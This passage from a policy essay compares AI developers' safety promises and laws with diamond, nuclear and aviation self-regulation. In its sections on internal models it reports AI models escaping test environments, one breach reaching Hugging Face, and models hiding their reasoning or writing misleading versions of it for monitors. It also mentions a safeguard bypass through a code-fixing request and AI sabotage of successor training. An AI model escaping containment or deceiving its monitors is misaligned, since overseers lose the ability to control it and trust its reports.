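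The Illinois audit will test whether a company did what its framework requires, but the company can loosen the framework before the audit. Certification under the reformed Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness. An auditor can still usefully find, for example, that a company skipped tests it had described in public. The company also hires the auditor, as Vale did at Brumadinho. The independence rule will matter most if it covers an auditor's hope of being hired again as well as shareholdings.

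In Europe, companies that have signed the Code must generally bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

### Protecting model weights

Wang and colleagues found that companies had published less about protecting model weights than about any other White House commitment. California now requires each large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against outsiders and its own staff, and to do what it describes. A company may redact details that would help an attacker, but it must say what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

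The statute does not require any particular level of protection. A company that plans to withstand a foreign intelligence service and one that plans to withstand only ordinary criminals would both comply. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. The same exclusion in a framework required by the statute would need an explanation, but it would be lawful.

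Because European law requires adequate cybersecurity, including for physical infrastructure, a regulator can object that a company's chosen level of protection is too low. "Adequate" is vague, so the requirement's force will depend on how the Commission and the courts apply it.

### Holding back a dangerous model

No state law gives an official the power to stop a release. In California a developer must consider its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold, breaking that promise is a violation, but the law itself sets no such limit.

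Legislatures in California and New York first passed stricter bills. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Legislature describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article and follows California's approach of requiring disclosure.

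Under the EU AI Act, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. This power covers only the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market, so it offers less protection against a model that a company keeps for itself. California's law covers internal use. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of using their models inside the company, to follow those frameworks, and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments.

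### Two weeks without Fable and Mythos

The only American authority that has forced a leading model off the market acted under export law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, partly from classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had built a workable structure but should have made it compulsory.

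Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos went to selected users. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

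Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that no leading developer could release anything under that standard. It still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, under a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

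Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered to give the government its models for testing before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating such weaknesses. Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this sequence to argue that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but the dates support its argument, because a company that has watched a rival lose its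 best products for two weeks has a strong reason to agree to the next request.

This pressure is stronger than any fine in the state laws, but it is a poor way to enforce safety promises. The government acted on national security grounds, and Anthropic had not failed a test in any safety pledge. Export controls concern foreigners, so they would do little about dangers from American users. The rules are also secret. The administration finished its framework in August, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. When Kimberley members expelled the Republic of Congo, anyone could compare its diamond exports with its mines, but nobody outside the June dispute could make a similar check.

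### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government explicit legal power to block a dangerous model. None had become law by 4 December 2026, the date of the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations.

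The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would do the most to stop companies weakening their own rules. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government standards, which a company could not change by rewriting its own framework. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

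Federal action could also weaken existing law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to override or penalise state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so Congress could override the whole law and a federal contract might override part of it. The three new bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

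### The case for leaving some promises voluntary

A company can change its policy much faster than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in February 2026 and strengthened its trust's role in outside review two months later. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Companies can lower their standards just as quickly, so speed is a better argument for voluntary promises when they go beyond a legal minimum.

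Companies can also try methods that nobody yet knows how to write into a statute. California's requirement to publish frameworks grew out of what companies had already been doing for two years. Outside review is at an earlier stage. When METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, it found problems with redaction and access that a legislature would have struggled to foresee. If Illinois settles on one form of audit too early, companies may buy that audit and stop inviting reviewers who ask harder questions.

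A bad rule can be hard to remove and can do harm in the meantime. Many Congolese miners lost their buyers because of the American conflict minerals law, and offshore regulators copied weak industry standards into law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the first RAISE text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Thresholds for dangerous abilities are especially easy to get wrong, since Anthropic found that it couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed some of them. A 15-day deadline for reporting a theft doesn't require measuring a model's abilities.

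The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that if officials must approve every model, they can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what models tell people. The secrecy around the June withdrawal makes this a practical concern. It is a stronger argument against unpublished rules and unreviewable decisions than against legislation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to require disclosure and allow appeals to the courts.

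To keep California's law from going out of date, its Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators would still have to pass any change, and until they did, the law would not cover a developer that learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power.

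## Where the comparison between mining and AI fails

California already expects to review its definition of a frontier model every year, whereas a rough diamond is the same thing now as it was when the Kimberley Process began in 2003. AI also differs from diamonds and oil in who makes the promises, how many make them and how much damage a broken promise could do. Some of these differences make AI companies easier to hold to their promises than the governments in the extractive regimes.

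### Companies instead of governments

No authority stands above the governments in the Kimberley Process. When Zimbabwe's army shot diggers at Marange, other members could do no more than refuse the country's stones. An AI company answers to the government of the country where it works, which can inspect it, fine it or take its products off the market. In June 2026, for example, an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company also has no sovereignty to defend, so it can't demand a veto as a condition of taking part.

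AI companies' promises are more likely to hold where a government uses its power over them, but no single government can inspect all the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Those companies came from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, among other places.

### A few developers

Kimberley officials have to trace diamonds from thousands of diggers through chains of middlemen. By contrast, six companies signed the White House Accord, and METR examined one of them closely with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

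Having few developers also reduces the risk that one of them releases a dangerous model by mistake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. Suppose several well-meaning developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If five developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty developers it is 64%.

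A small group of companies can agree more easily on any safety standard, strict or weak. Competition law hinders both kinds of agreement, because a deal among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. Trout suggests that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers own together. The insurer could then set safety conditions with the government's approval. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

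Having few developers makes a broken promise easier to detect, but it does less to make companies keep their promises, because each still gains by getting ahead of the others.

### Sealing a diamond and checking a model

If someone steals a diamond from a sealed parcel, the parcel weighs less than its certificate states. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the company has to notice the copying itself. It also can't undo the theft by recovering the stolen file, since the thief can make more copies.

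A model is easier to certify than a diamond in one respect. Officials can't trace a stone to its mine, but an auditor could use a hash, a short code calculated from a model's file of weights, to confirm that a company released the same model it had tested. Changing any part of the file changes the hash.

The hash would not show how the company was using the model. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal system change code or start training runs, which no public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Two systems built on the same model can therefore carry very different risks. Staff also keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to others, with no release date to prompt a new check.

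*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also points out that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards or which results count in a clinical trial. A promise to test models is therefore harder to verify than a promise to seal parcels of diamonds, and less likely to be kept.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Kimberley trade ban works because a rough diamond earns its owner almost nothing until it is sold, whereas an AI model can be valuable to its developer without any customers. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and said that it routinely trained exploratory models for its own use. A government that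 closed its market to Model 2 would not have stopped Anthropic from using it internally.

Models can also cause trouble before release. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in an internal test, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models at Anthropic and Meta have also gotten out of their test environments.

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a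 misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits first.

The sources were anonymous, but neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

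Anthropic is right about internal models. Withholding a model prevents strangers from using it to plan an attack, which matters most for biological weapons. It does not prevent the model from escaping, a spy from stealing it or an employee from misusing it. The company also still gets much of the model's benefit. A company that promised only not to release a dangerous model could therefore keep its word and still take many of the risks. The Seoul commitments are stronger on this point because they cover development as well as deployment.

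Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also describes controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round a company's rules on internal use, but as a recommendation to the whole industry.

The law covers internal models only loosely. California's rules on internal use apply to models that a company uses "extensively", but Kwon and Casper note that the statute does not define the word. In the EU, much depends on whether a company is doing research or has put a system into service for its own use. Users, journalists and rivals may notice faults in a publicly released model, but they do not see internal ones, so regulators may not even know that an internal model exists.

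*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that companies should report, including how long a model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, who has access and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, and the public would get summaries. The paper also warns against publishing too much, because news that one company had moved computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same.

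These reports would help, but companies would still be the only source of the information. Internal use weakens AI companies' promises more than any other difference from the diamond trade, because it removes the penalty that has worked best in that trade.

### Months instead of decades

Rules in the extractive regimes last years or decades. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months of that period.

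AI companies have some reason to change their safety rules quickly, because a threshold written for one generation of models may make no sense for the next. But frequent changes make the companies' promises less reliable. By the time an outsider establishes that a company tested a model badly, the company may have replaced both the model and the rule. Outsiders also find it harder to tell a necessary update from a weakened commitment.

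### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments can correct many failures of an extractive regime later, though nobody could undo the killings at Marange. Kimberley members readmitted the Republic of Congo three years after removing it, and Nigeria can still collect royalties that oil companies should have paid years ago.

Some AI harms would leave no second chance. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors, and so "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

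Penalties after the event deter a company less when the harm could exceed what the company is worth, because it couldn't pay for all of it. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a risk that could cause $10 trillion of damage, a court could make it pay for a tenth at most. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, so insurers could not cover the rest.

Companies also learn little about rare disasters until one happens. A firm that has a small accident every month learns how careful it needs to be, while a firm that has had none may just have been lucky. Trout adds that the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. AI companies are therefore less likely than mining companies to keep promises backed only by later punishment. But fear of a disaster can make companies more likely to keep their promises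 if they all expect to suffer for one company's mistake.

### How nuclear operators police one another

Nuclear operators and airlines have long had to prevent rare disasters, and voluntary bodies have helped them do it. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from each industry and concluded that voluntary initiatives could serve an important function in AI by using the companies' own expertise. They made five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

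American utilities founded their safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They realised the public would blame all of them for one operator's carelessness, and described themselves as "hostages of each other". They had reason to worry, since they had ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO.

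Experts from INPO and other utilities review every American reactor about every two years, and chief executives hear the findings in person (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). INPO also privately shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst at a yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Kimberley reviewers have no comparable way to embarrass a government that ignores them.

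INPO can't fine anyone, but the utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. INPO has also turned to the government when peer pressure failed. Trout describes how it got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by giving damning information to the regulator.

That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses every plant, writes binding rules, keeps its own inspectors on site and can fine an operator or revoke its licence. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the commission was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. INPO aims for standards above the legal minimum, so its members' disagreements about excellence don't affect that minimum.

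The arrangement has drawbacks. INPO keeps its reports secret, arguing that utilities would be less frank if the public could read them. Defenders of secrecy in Kimberley reviews make the same argument, but the commission's resident inspectors must read INPO's evaluations, so an official with legal powers at least knows what they contain. A good voluntary body can also lead a regulator to do less. In 1982 the commission cut back one kind of inspection because INPO was doing similar work. Later, about twelve times in two years, it did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public lost some information.

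### What airlines share

Airlines compete harder than the old regional utilities did, yet they pool information about safety. American carriers voluntarily contribute data to a protected system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which analysts search for warning signs that a single airline might miss. Accident investigators gained case-by-case access to summaries from the system in 2012, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group.

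The Federal Aviation Administration's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* shows that the agency helps run this work and meets airlines regularly through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The airlines' international trade association also has a voluntary audit programme, which one of the association's advisers described to American investigators as a tool to complement "what the regulator does by law".

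Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an American airline flight below 1 in 98 million and proposes a similar safety team for AI companies. Data sharing is only part of the reason for that low risk, along with better aircraft, training and compulsory rules. Sharing would also be harder for AI companies, because a full account of how a model escaped might reveal how its developer trains or uses it. An airline can warn others about a faulty valve without giving away anything of commercial value.

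### Which industries AI resembles

Ellis explained why other industries would struggle to copy INPO. The nuclear utilities had all lived through an accident that transformed their industry. They mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. The table compares these conditions with those in the diamond and AI industries.

| Condition | Diamonds | American nuclear power | Leading AI companies |
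|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 Kimberley participants | 26 utilities in 2015 | Six in the White House Accord |
| Competition | Strong | Limited | Strong |
| Technology | Simple and stable | Nearly identical plants | Secret and changing |
| Shared shock | Wars and fear of a boycott | Three Mile Island | None on that scale |
| Legal power behind the rules | Customs law in member countries | Licences and resident inspectors | Mostly disclosure laws in the US; power to restrict models in the EU |

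AI companies resemble nuclear operators in their small number, their expertise and the size of the worst accident they could cause, but their rivalry and secrecy are more like those of mining and oil companies. The United States also regulates them more as it regulated offshore drilling before 2010 than as it regulates nuclear power. Because rivalry and secrecy tempt companies to break or rewrite their promises, the mining record is the better guide to what AI companies will do if governments leave them alone.

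An accident could change this. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had begun a wider shift in how AI labs thought about safety. But the breach did not threaten the AI industry's survival the way Three Mile Island threatened the nuclear industry's. Trout wrote in 2025 that the Frontier Model Forum might be the beginning of an AI equivalent of INPO but had "a very long way to go".

Anthropic's policy suggests that independent bodies could review companies' safety arguments and enforce high standards on a voluntary basis for now, and that third parties should eventually govern all the leading developers. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the government was already licensing reactors when the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so INPO could report a member that ignored it to the regulator. A similar AI body founded today would have no American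 regulator that could withdraw a defiant company's licence.
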